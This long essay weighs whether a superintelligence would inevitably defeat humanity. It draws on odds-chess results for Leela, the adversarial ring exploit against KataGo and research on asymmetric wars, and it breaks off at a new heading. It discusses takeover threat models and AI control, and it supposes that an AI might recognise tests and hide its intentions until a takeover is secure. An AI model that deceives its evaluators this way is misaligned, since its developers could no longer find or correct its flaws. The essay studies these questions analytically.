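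### Why an ordinary engine plays badly from behind

An ordinary engine looks for the move that works out best if the opponent replies perfectly. This makes sense when the game is level. When the engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it just picks the one that loses least.

Suppose an engine that started with missing pieces has two moves available against a human opponent. A quiet move gives it a 5 per cent chance of winning. The other move sets a trap: if the human finds the one good reply, the engine's chance drops to 3 per cent, but if the human misses it, the chance rises to 40 per cent. An engine that assumes the best reply plays the quiet move, because 5 per cent is higher than 3 per cent. But if the human would miss the good reply three times in ten, the trap gives the engine a winning chance of 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 14 per cent.

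To choose the trap, an engine must predict human mistakes, and strong play alone does not enable it to do so. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior (2020)* introduced Maia, a program that imitates human play, and compared it with versions of Stockfish that looked only a limited number of moves ahead. These versions chose the same move as the human only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Weakening an engine until it wins about as often as a person does not make it play like that person. The match was also worse for weaker humans: one version agreed with 1900-rated players 5 percentage points more often than with 1100-rated ones. So the stronger side may also have trouble predicting moves, particularly the errors of an opponent who sees much less than it does.

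A version of Leela Chess Zero overcame this problem. Leela is a free program that volunteers modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the developers further trained Leela's neural network on games in which it started without a knight against an engine that emulated strong human play. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* identifies these opponents as Maia networks. Leela's network learned which unsound-looking positions people tend to misplay.

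It also learned to avoid the even trades that titotal had relied on. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the odds engines on his home computers and chooses their settings. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) disputes a forum member's suggestion that this style works only on humans. He argues that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

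### Contempt

Chess programmers call settings that make an engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself "contempt". One recent form fixed a fault in the Leela odds engines, which had played worse when they had more time per move.

Leela explores possible continuations one at a time. On the opponent's turn, it first explores several plausible replies, then concentrates on whichever has turned out best for the opponent. A short search still gives weight to human mistakes, but a long one finds the refutation of each of Leela's traps and assumes the opponent will play it. Its developers therefore limited it to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

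Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed a different search for the two sides. On its own turns, the engine searches normally. On the opponent's turns, it searches normally only until it has made a fixed number of visits to the position, then freezes the proportions it has reached:

chance of exploring a reply = visits to that reply before the freeze / all visits before the freeze

In the example above, suppose the freeze comes after ten visits, seven to the good reply and three to the mistake. The engine will keep giving the mistake a 30 per cent probability, however much more it searches. It can therefore look further ahead when choosing its own moves without modelling the opponent as equally far-sighted.

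Joshi tested both versions at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Win rate with standard search | Win rate with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With standard search, examining 25 times as many positions cut the win rate from 35 to 25 per cent. With search-contempt, the same increase raised it from 58 to 82 per cent. Joshi invented the method and tested it against only one opponent, so the exact figures may differ against other opponents. He also reports that it improved the Leela bots by about 150 Elo points against humans online.

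Both versions of the engine had the same rules and network but different assumptions about the opponent. When the assumption was false, extra thinking made the engine play worse. A superintelligence could have the same weakness if it planned against idealised humans. But one of titotal's readers points out that an AI system would have taken in nearly all the world's information, including a great deal about how people make mistakes.

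### Results against grandmasters

Until recently, grandmasters could outscore a leading engine at knight odds, where the engine starts without one of its knights. Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in its matches against grandmasters at these odds. In 2024 the retrained Leela played 18 games at the same odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2, according to Marcogio9.

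Humans held their own for a while when they had much more time to think. In January 2025 Leela played a match at classical speed, the slow format of traditional tournaments, against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov. Leela examined 20,000 positions per move and used an opening repertoire that Kaufman had prepared (Naphth, 2025, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*). With one game left, Benjamin led 4–3 and could no longer lose the match (post in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025).

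The best-known opponent was Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, who played three matches in 2025. The first, at queen odds and bullet speed (a minute or two per player), ended in a draw. The second was at knight odds, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, recounts that Nakamura intended to play three games, but after winning the first and losing the next two, he kept playing in the hope of a second win. He finished with 1 win, 2 draws and 13 losses, a score of 12.5 per cent. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent against the same version in 80 games, without a win.

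Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned a few games early because he was only interested in winning, and that 13–3 might have been a fairer score than 14–2. Another grandmaster, David Paravyan, played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before he won one.

Kaufman expected a third match, at rook odds, to be a toss-up. Nakamura lost it 9½–4½, with 2 wins, 5 draws and 7 losses, even though he moved first in 8 of the 14 games. Kaufman says the bot was running on a somewhat better graphics card by then, but he thinks this made only a modest difference. Nakamura was surprised to lose. He and Kaufman had both overestimated the advantage of an extra rook, despite knowing the game and the engine extremely well.

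### The Jerusalem tournament

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a stricter test than blitz games, in which blunders may favour the machine. On 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem, where organisers could watch for cheating and offered prize money for wins and draws. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card in Kaufman's home.

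Leela gave rook odds in 31 of the 38 games, winning 18 of them, drawing 8 and losing 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, and the project credits it with a performance rating of 2321, the rating at which a player would expect that score. The Elo formula gives the same figure, since 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, corresponds to a rating 155 points above the opponents' average. That is just above the 2300 that FIDE requires for its third-highest title, FIDE Master.

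The figure of 2321 comes from only 31 games, so its 95 per cent margin of error is wide, from about 2220 to 2460. The figure may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

The project checked the humans' games with Lichess's accuracy score, which compares each move with Stockfish's preferences. No human won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Typically a player made one serious error in a complicated position, which brought the game close to level, and then lost through several small ones.

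Leela also won both of its games at knight odds, one of them against the highest-rated player in the field. When it started without either knight, it won only one game, drew three and lost one, and one of the draws was due to a computer crash.

### How much time matters

Comparing Leela's rook-odds games in Jerusalem with its rook-odds blitz games gives a rough estimate of how much extra thinking time helps its human opponents. In blitz, against players from the world's top 50 at that speed, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, at classical speed, its performance rating was 2321, nearly 600 points lower.

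Part of that gap may come from the strength of the opponents rather than the time control. The blitz opponents were more than 500 points stronger than the players in Jerusalem, and Leela's performance rating tends to rise with the strength of the field. When the opening has gone badly for it, Leela often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept, while stronger players play on and often lose.

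In an earlier forum discussion of Nakamura's knight-odds match, Kaufman suggested that tripling Nakamura's time, to ten minutes plus five seconds a move, would make the contest about even. One reader replied that a 14–2 score implies a gap of 338 rating points, which seemed far too much for the extra time to close. Kaufman agreed and lowered his estimate of the extra time's value to roughly 200 points.

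He later estimated that, at classical speed, Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster, when it starts without a knight. The best humans should therefore still beat Leela at rook odds in slow chess, and a player shouldn't need exceptional talent to beat it in a slow game when it starts without both knights.

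The project returned to blitz for its largest public test of a bigger handicap. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a bot that started without its queen against an opponent missing a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) defines beating the bot as a winning score over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. At three minutes per player, the bot scored over 86 per cent in its first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move.

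Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize with 20 points to the bot's 14, despite a losing score on the first day. The international master Felix Xie had the next-best score, 25–32, and few others reached 30 per cent. The games the bot lost lasted more than 70 moves on average, and many players failed to win endings in which they were still a piece ahead. The bot was not using a network trained for that handicap. On 21 March Kaufman opened a further challenge, at three minutes per player against a bot without its knights.

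Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected in the forum thread that blitz results prove nothing because it is so easy to overlook something simple. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, answered that titled players will not play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He added that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plus a second per move plays about as well as a 2200 player with half an hour, so readers can subtract several hundred points from a blitz rating to estimate the equivalent strength in a slower game. This is a reasonable way to work out who would win, but it only partly answers Whittington's objection. Another forum member observed that a bot a queen down cannot win, or even draw, unless the human blunders.

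### Why an extra piece is worth more to a strong player

As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father played without a queen. As an adult, he beat a far stronger player who also played without a queen. He explains this with a passage from Kaufman, who has played many games at knight odds against his students.

| Player who gives the knight | Player with an even chance | What the knight is worth |
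|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 points |
| Average eight-year-olds | Average eight-year-olds | about 50 points |

Kaufman estimates that receiving a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master. He thinks it is worth less to weak players because they often lose pieces by accident, so a lead of one piece seldom lasts.

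A crude model shows how much more an extra knight helps when players make fewer mistakes. Suppose two equally good players each drop pieces at random moments, and whoever has more pieces at the end wins, with equal numbers counting as a draw. If each drops four pieces per game on average, a player who starts a knight ahead will score about 64 per cent, equivalent to an advantage of about 100 Elo points. If each drops an average of one piece every ten games, the player with the extra knight will score about 95 per cent, equivalent to over 500 points.

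Outside chess, too, a government's larger army or budget probably helps only to the extent that the government can avoid squandering it under pressure from an opponent who is trying to provoke mistakes. Humanity has long experience using its resources against other people but none against a superintelligence, so it might be closer to the eight-year-old than those resources suggest.

### How far to trust the results

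Most of these numbers come from the people who build the engine. Kaufman runs the bots, picks their settings, organises the challenges and calculates the ratings. But he reports his losses and corrects his estimates when readers object, and anyone can replay the games on Lichess. The more serious problem is that the bots played mostly against volunteers who could stop whenever they liked. By 6 December 2025, the bots had played over a million games, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds.

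*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* independently analysed a large set of these games, and its author suspects that the data is biased in Leela's favour. People who start to win get bored and move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay to find out why. Leela also replies almost at once, and humans tend to match its pace and play worse than usual. A commenter adds that people may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. The author compares playing Leela to playing chess while tired, when wins don't feel difficult but the player keeps blundering.

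People also improve with practice. One commenter with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 lost his first few games at queen odds and needed about 70 games to get his score above 50%. Another, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela on about his ninth attempt when it started without any bishops or knights. Xiong said his earlier bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him win the prize.

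Because the humans had practiced against the engine, these scores overstate how well they would do in a first meeting. People could not play a hundred trial wars against a superintelligence to learn its habits. But the engine had also practiced, in the games its developers used to train it, and an AI might also be unable to rehearse a takeover, except in simulation.

### What the results imply about an AI's position

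titotal's central claim has survived. Enough missing material beats any engine: a beginner can win against one that has lost all its bishops and knights, and at the extreme anyone can beat a lone king. A rogue AI that people discovered early, on servers they could switch off, might be in a position much worse than that of a player without a queen. The results also support two of the sceptics' practical suggestions. Slowing the contest down helped the humans by hundreds of points, and simplifying it helped wherever they could manage it, because a superior player with few pieces left has little to be superior with.

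But his experiment put the threshold far too low. An 1100-rated player won 90 per cent of games against Stockfish without its queen, so Stockfish was playing like someone rated about 720. The Leela Chess Zero project now says that a human needs to be close to an international master, or rated about 2400, to break even at queen odds in blitz. Titotal doesn't mention playing with a clock, but that difference can hardly account for a gap of about 1,700 points. The engine had the same pieces in both cases, and developers had changed only how it used them.

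Defenders of the argument can fairly say that this is the kind of mistake they warn about, because people called a position safe based on how the strongest available engine handled it. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the queen-odds bot's Lichess rating at about 1800 at rapid, a slower speed than blitz. By December of that year, a post in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev (2024)* noted that nobody, including players rated over 2800 at bullet, had a winning score against it at one minute per player. Anyone who measures a safety margin against today's AI systems has to allow for a system that somebody, or the AI itself, has specifically prepared to win from behind.

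Chess odds also measure only one kind of handicap, which is missing pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares them with AI control, which is research on getting useful work out of AI systems that might be hostile. Researchers in that field plan to limit how long an AI can reason in private, how much it knows about the defences and whether it can learn from failed attempts. Leela had no such limits. It saw the whole board, knew every rule and had trained on this exact situation. An AI that started with few resources and also lacked those advantages would do worse than a material count suggests.

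Other differences help the AI. When a chess game at odds begins, the weaker player knows that there is a game, who the opponent is and which pieces are missing. One of titotal's readers argued that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would not let people find out about the fight until it had secured the win. If so, titotal's scenario of early discovery requires the AI either to make a mistake or to show its intentions while it is still too weak to hide them. Either is plausible, since less capable systems will exist first, but odds chess can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

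titotal also raised the possibility that a less intelligent AI under human control could beat a more intelligent one that had gone rogue. The figures for strong and weak players make this more plausible than it sounds. An extra piece is worth most to a player who rarely blunders, and Kaufman thinks that the odds engines gain less over ordinary engines when the opponent is another traditional engine instead of a human or a program that imitates one. A reliable machine would be better than people at holding on to a large lead. People would also have to keep it on their side, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would know how to do.

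## How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

A chess player who starts with enough extra pieces can beat a much stronger opponent. In February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest programs for the board game Go without any head start. He also won after giving the program a large one.

All five premises seemed to favour the program. It played to win, and one side's win was the other's loss. Programs of its kind had ratings far above any human's, and Go leaves even more room for skill than chess. The program never started from a worse position than Pelrine. Anyone forecasting from these premises would have been almost certain that Pelrine would lose.

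### Training a program to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. It learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo would be rated about 4500 if it examined about 500 positions per move. The best human was rated 3845 and, by the Elo formula, would score about two points in 100 games against it.

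The researchers then trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a copy of KataGo that did not change during training. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Like the Leela engines in odds chess, it planned against its actual opponent.

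An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more deeply. It played about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total. Its training still used 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's, because games against an opponent that searches deeply take a lot of computation.

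A game of Go ends when both players pass, and an early adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass when behind on points. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too soon, this adversary lost every game. They then repeated the training, and the new adversary found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
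|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they come from few games. But KataGo is already far stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour even on a powerful home computer.

### The ring

The adversary won by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It first placed a small group that looked lost, and KataGo joined its stones into a closed ring while surrounding that group. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside until it could capture it. KataGo could have saved the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it first. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might find a saving move.

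KataGo's network typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. According to Wu, the network judges a group's safety by passing information along its stones. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network counts the same empty points several times and rates the group as much safer than it is. Rings are very rare in normal play, so KataGo had learned little about them from playing itself.

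More search corrected some of KataGo's mistakes but not others. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, after examining 1,600 positions, had made a move that turned a win into a loss. When it examined 500,000, it found a good move in eight of the ten. They then took five positions from games it had lost while examining a million positions per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five after examining a billion.

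The adversary was a bad player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points and then by 65.5. The adversary also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended up with a beginner's rank.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Mezha.Media quoted him as saying the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

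His 14 wins came against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest program then available on the server. According to the team's online record, *Human games*, he still captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top human would beat practically anyone. He won six of nine games against the Go program Leela Zero when it examined 4,096 positions per move, and he beat both Leela Zero and KataGo when they examined 100,000.

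The weakness was not peculiar to KataGo. Without any further training, the adversary won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program. Other people have since used the ring to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose network is not public.

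### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. Within six months the original adversary could no longer win a game against KataGo with a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

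Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a version of KataGo that Wu had trained for another year, along with two fixes of their own. For the first, over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they built a new program around a transformer, a different type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the weakness.

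| Repair | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 positions per move | Adversary's training computation, as a share of its target's |
|---|---|---|
| Rings in KataGo's training (version of May 2024) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 78% | 467% |

The last share is so high because the transformer program had far less training than KataGo, and because the figure includes the original adversary's training. With this much search, the program was roughly as strong as the best humans. As it trained, it became stronger in ordinary play and also more vulnerable to the original adversary.

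All three new adversaries still won with rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. A human who can defend against one kind of ring can almost certainly defend against the others, but the networks had apparently learned only about particular kinds. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no ring. It made KataGo's December 2023 version needlessly give away two stones in a way that brought one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. That version lost 91 per cent of games when it searched 512 positions per move.

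The repairs did make attacks harder. A new adversary trained only against the final version of the nine-round program won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. But the defence kept failing because it covered only attacks the defenders had already seen.

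### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating measures how well a player does on average against the opponents it meets. Suppose a program scores 99 per cent against ordinary opponents but loses every game to anyone who knows a certain trick. If one opponent in 1,000 knows it, the program's score falls to 98.9 per cent and its rating drops by only about 17 points, so the rating would hardly show the weakness.

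Worst-case strength is how well a player does against whichever opponent is best at beating it. KataGo had very high average strength but poor worst-case strength. Playing against itself improved its average strength much more than its worst-case strength, because a copy of KataGo had the same blind spot and did not target it. The argument about superintelligence therefore needs a stronger premise about skill, that an AI would beat people who had spent years looking for its flaws as well as people who play in the usual way.

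Stockfish also has blind spots, although it still beats every human. The main example in *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* is a blocked position where White has extra pieces but no way through, and Black can move the king back and forth. A human sees that the game is a draw. Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the point where the fifty-move rule applies, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero does no better on such positions. One commenter explains that Stockfish's developers test every change in games between versions of the engine, and that recognising these positions has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

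Stockfish and KataGo both have blind spots that a beginner can see, but the consequences are very different. When Stockfish mistakes a draw for a win, it usually loses half a point at most, and a human first has to reach such a position against an engine that outplays them everywhere else. KataGo's mistake lost it the game, and the adversary could cause that mistake almost every time. An AI's blind spots would therefore help people only if they could deliberately steer the AI into one and the resulting mistake were large enough to settle the conflict.

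A strong amateur who doesn't know about rings will still lose to KataGo. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that no human could win because almost any human would lose. For about three years, enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo to practise and analyse their games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness.

### Whether a general AI would have the same problem

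Defenders of the argument can reply that the researchers had advantages that people would not have in a conflict with a superintelligence. They could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and they did so over about a million games, using computation equivalent to about six years on a single data-centre graphics chip. As with odds chess, people could not rehearse a war in this way.

This reply is strong once a conflict has started, but weaker before that. An AI's developers have its network and can run copies of it in as many simulated situations as their computing power allows. They could also look for flaws in a weaker AI and try them on a stronger one, as Pelrine used what he had learned from games against KataGo to beat Leela Zero. But KataGo plays the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A superintelligence might recognise a test and hide how it would act in a real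 conflict, so the developers could count only on finding flaws that it did not know about or could not conceal.

The other reply is that KataGo could not adapt. Its network stays fixed during play and it has no memory of earlier games, so Pelrine could use the same plan repeatedly. A novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, but nobody could warn KataGo, which needed months of extra training and still failed against new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence that updates while the program is in use might work better, but they did not test one.

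A general AI would probably be much better at this. It could read about an attack, remember it and warn other copies, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face passed on what they had learned. A trick that worked once might not work again, let alone 14 times out of 15. But learning from a defeat helps only if the AI gets another chance. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent almost until it lost its ring, and an AI with a similar gap in its judgement might also get no warning the first time.

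People would then have to find the flaw without teaching the AI about it. They might do this by practising on copies that keep no memory of the tests, as the researchers did with KataGo. The flaw would also have to last until the conflict, despite any further training and anything the AI worked out about itself.

It is less clear that a general AI would have such flaws. KataGo learned only from games between near-identical players, while a general AI would learn from far more varied material, including accounts of how other systems had failed. Tseng and colleagues, however, think the variety of the real world makes AI harder to make reliable in open-ended settings than in Go. Go has fixed rules and a limited number of legal moves, and the defenders knew exactly which weakness they were trying to remove, but they still could not make a program reliable.

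Powerful AI systems will probably keep making mistakes that people find absurd, but many of those mistakes would not decide a conflict. An AI might misread a picture or give a ridiculous answer to a strangely worded question and lose nothing important. KataGo could not avoid the opponent who knew its weakness, and had to reply to every move on the same board. Outside a game, an AI might be able to avoid situations it handled badly, if it knew which ones they were.

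## Why materially weaker sides win some wars

KataGo had to answer every move on the board, but a guerrilla army can refuse a battle it expects to lose. Some guerrilla armies have beaten opponents with far more people, money and weapons. Scholars call a war between sides of very unequal material strength an asymmetric conflict. The results of about 200 such wars give some idea of how often the side with more resources wins outside a game.

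### Unequal stakes

For more than sixty years France held Indochina, which included Vietnam, with a locally based army of 15,000. After the Vietnamese began a guerrilla war in 1946, France sent nearly 200,000 soldiers and still lost by 1954. The United States later sent about 500,000 soldiers there and also withdrew. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain such defeats.

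He starts from the fact that the Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States. However many soldiers they killed, the larger country could send more. Even at the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population. The guerrillas could therefore win only by making it politically impossible for the other government to keep fighting.

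People under occupation put the war before everything else because their survival depends on it, while the outside power has many other demands on its resources. As casualties and costs rise, people at home ask why they should bear them, soldiers become less willing to die, and critics attack the army's methods. Mack notes that the bombing of Dresden caused no moral outrage in Britain, which was fighting for its survival, while the bombing of civilian areas in Vietnam met widespread protest.

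A guerrilla army can win a war while losing battles. French forces destroyed the rebels' network in Algiers, but France gave up the war within four years.

This mechanism works only if one side can leave without losing everything. Mack treats white settlers in places like Rhodesia and South Africa as a separate case, because they stood to lose their whole position and would therefore use almost any amount of force. He expected them to be, in many ways, a more formidable enemy than the much stronger countries that had founded the colonies.

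### Opposite approaches

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) objected that unequal stakes don't explain why some asymmetric wars end quickly while others drag on, or why weak sides have won more often over time. He proposed that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact.

A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually in conventional battles. An indirect approach tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. Guerrillas do this by wearing down an invader, and invaders do it by terrorising civilians. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side keeps its full advantage and should win quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid the effects of that advantage until the stronger side tires of the war.

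To test this, he listed 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because large states have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if the stronger side still had at least five times the weaker side's power. He could identify both sides' strategies in about 170 of the wars.

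| | Both sides used the same approach | The sides used opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side won | 76% | 37% |
| Average length of war | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |

His 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, updates the list to 200 wars, of which the stronger side won 71.5 per cent. That share fell steadily over time. The last column of the next table comes from the 2001 article.

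| Period | Stronger side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 49% | 22% |

The tenfold advantage in power that makes a side "strong" is smaller than it sounds, because the measure multiplies population by armed forces, which in effect counts a country's size twice. A country with 3.2 times as many people as its neighbour and an army 3.2 times as large just qualifies. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates, including the Korean War, as losses for the stronger side.

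The result for opposite approaches comes from only 22 wars, and the stronger side failed to win 14 of them. Strategy also explains little of the rise in the weaker side's success rate. If the weaker side had always won 24 per cent of same-approach wars and 63 per cent of opposite-approach wars, the change in strategies would have raised its success rate by about six percentage points between the first and last periods, but the actual rise was 39 points.

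The labels are uncertain too. Arreguín-Toft (2007), in *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys*, gives three examples of insurgents who beat a conventional army with an indirect strategy: the Vietnamese against France, the Vietcong against the United States and the Afghans against the Soviet Union. But the appendix to his 2001 article lists all three as same-approach wars, which his theory predicts the stronger side will win. A footnote there classes the American war in Vietnam as opposite-approach. Each side in these wars used several strategies, so researchers might disagree about which single label fits a whole war.

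The decline seems better established than the explanation for it. In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli made their own judgements about 66 wars in which a foreign power fought insurgents. The foreign power won 72 per cent of those before 1946 and 48 per cent of those after.

### Machines and war aims

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) attribute much of the decline in states' success against insurgents to vehicles. Guerrillas hide among civilians, so an army needs local people to identify them. Nineteenth-century soldiers moved on foot or horseback and took much of their food from the places they passed through, which brought them into constant contact with residents. Soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles and live on well-supplied bases learn much less.

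Lyall and Wilson tested whether mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, using 286 insurgencies since 1800 (the blog post *Human Endeavor of War*, 2009, gives the same figure) and a comparison of two American divisions in Iraq that relied on vehicles to different degrees. They found that states with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Mechanisation spread in the same decades as nationalism and mass media, so their effects over two centuries are hard to separate. But if Lyall and Wilson are right, adding up each side's tanks would mislead a forecaster, because tanks help in one kind of fighting but reduce the information an army gets in another.

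*War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan, 2007) looks at what the stronger side wants. An army can seize territory or remove a government by force. But if the stronger side wants a government or population to change its behaviour, the weaker side decides how much suffering to accept before it complies. Strong states are more likely to underestimate the cost of such a war, because an enemy's determination is harder to measure than its troop numbers.

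Patricia L. Sullivan examined all 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The major powers failed to achieve their aims in 39 per cent of them, according to University of Georgia news pages. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile of Sullivan summarises a follow-up from 2008. Interventions with aims that brute force could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those that depended on the other side's compliance lasted 36 months, and fewer than half succeeded.

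Sullivan's model, which also considers factors such as each side's allies, gave the right result in 80 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting that the major power would win. The model gave the Soviet Union a 7 per cent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 per cent chance in the 1991 Gulf War, although both were far stronger than their opponents. If she tested the model on the same conflicts she used to build it, it would probably do worse on new ones.

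### Four explanations of one war

Arreguín-Toft estimates that the United States and its allies had about 53 times the material power of North Vietnam. He divides the war into several contests that took place at roughly the same time.

From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. North Vietnam defended itself with fighter aircraft and missiles, and did not give in. American forces nearly always won large ground battles. The North's commanders studied these defeats and told their units to get so close to American troops that the Americans could not safely call in artillery. They also moved more of their effort into the guerrilla war, where American units relied on artillery and air strikes that killed many civilians and turned others against the Americans. The Americans adapted as well. Their Phoenix programme targeted the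 guerrillas' leaders and badly damaged their organisation.

Arreguín-Toft concludes that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. The United States still withdrew four years later without achieving its aim of an independent, non-communist South Vietnam.

Mack would explain the weaker side's success by the unequal stakes. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, the communist side suffered heavy losses but convinced many Americans that the war would not end soon. President Johnson decided not to run for re-election, and for the first time the government refused an army request for more resources, turning down another 200,000 men.

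Arreguín-Toft agrees that public opinion ended the war, but argues that it could do so only because the war lasted so long. He also doubts that the United States cared as little as the theory of unequal stakes implies. In his account, American leaders limited the war mainly because they feared that China would intervene and start a third world war.

Lyall and Wilson's explanation fits both the army's reliance on firepower and the experience of small US Marine units that worked alongside villagers to protect one village at a time. These units were militarily effective, but their method took years, and the American public was unwilling to wait that long. Sullivan would emphasize that the United States needed North Vietnam to stop trying to take the South, which bombing could encourage but not guarantee.

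These explanations are compatible, and one war isn't enough to tell how much weight each deserves. It is also easy to find reasons for a result once you know it.

In 1969 the North Vietnamese leadership expected American opinion to force President Nixon to withdraw, and prepared to wait for as long as that took. The materially weaker side had predicted the outcome correctly. The American commander William Westmoreland had also predicted the outcome shortly before the Tet Offensive, when he declared that "the enemy's hopes are bankrupt".

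### When a few hundred men took an empire

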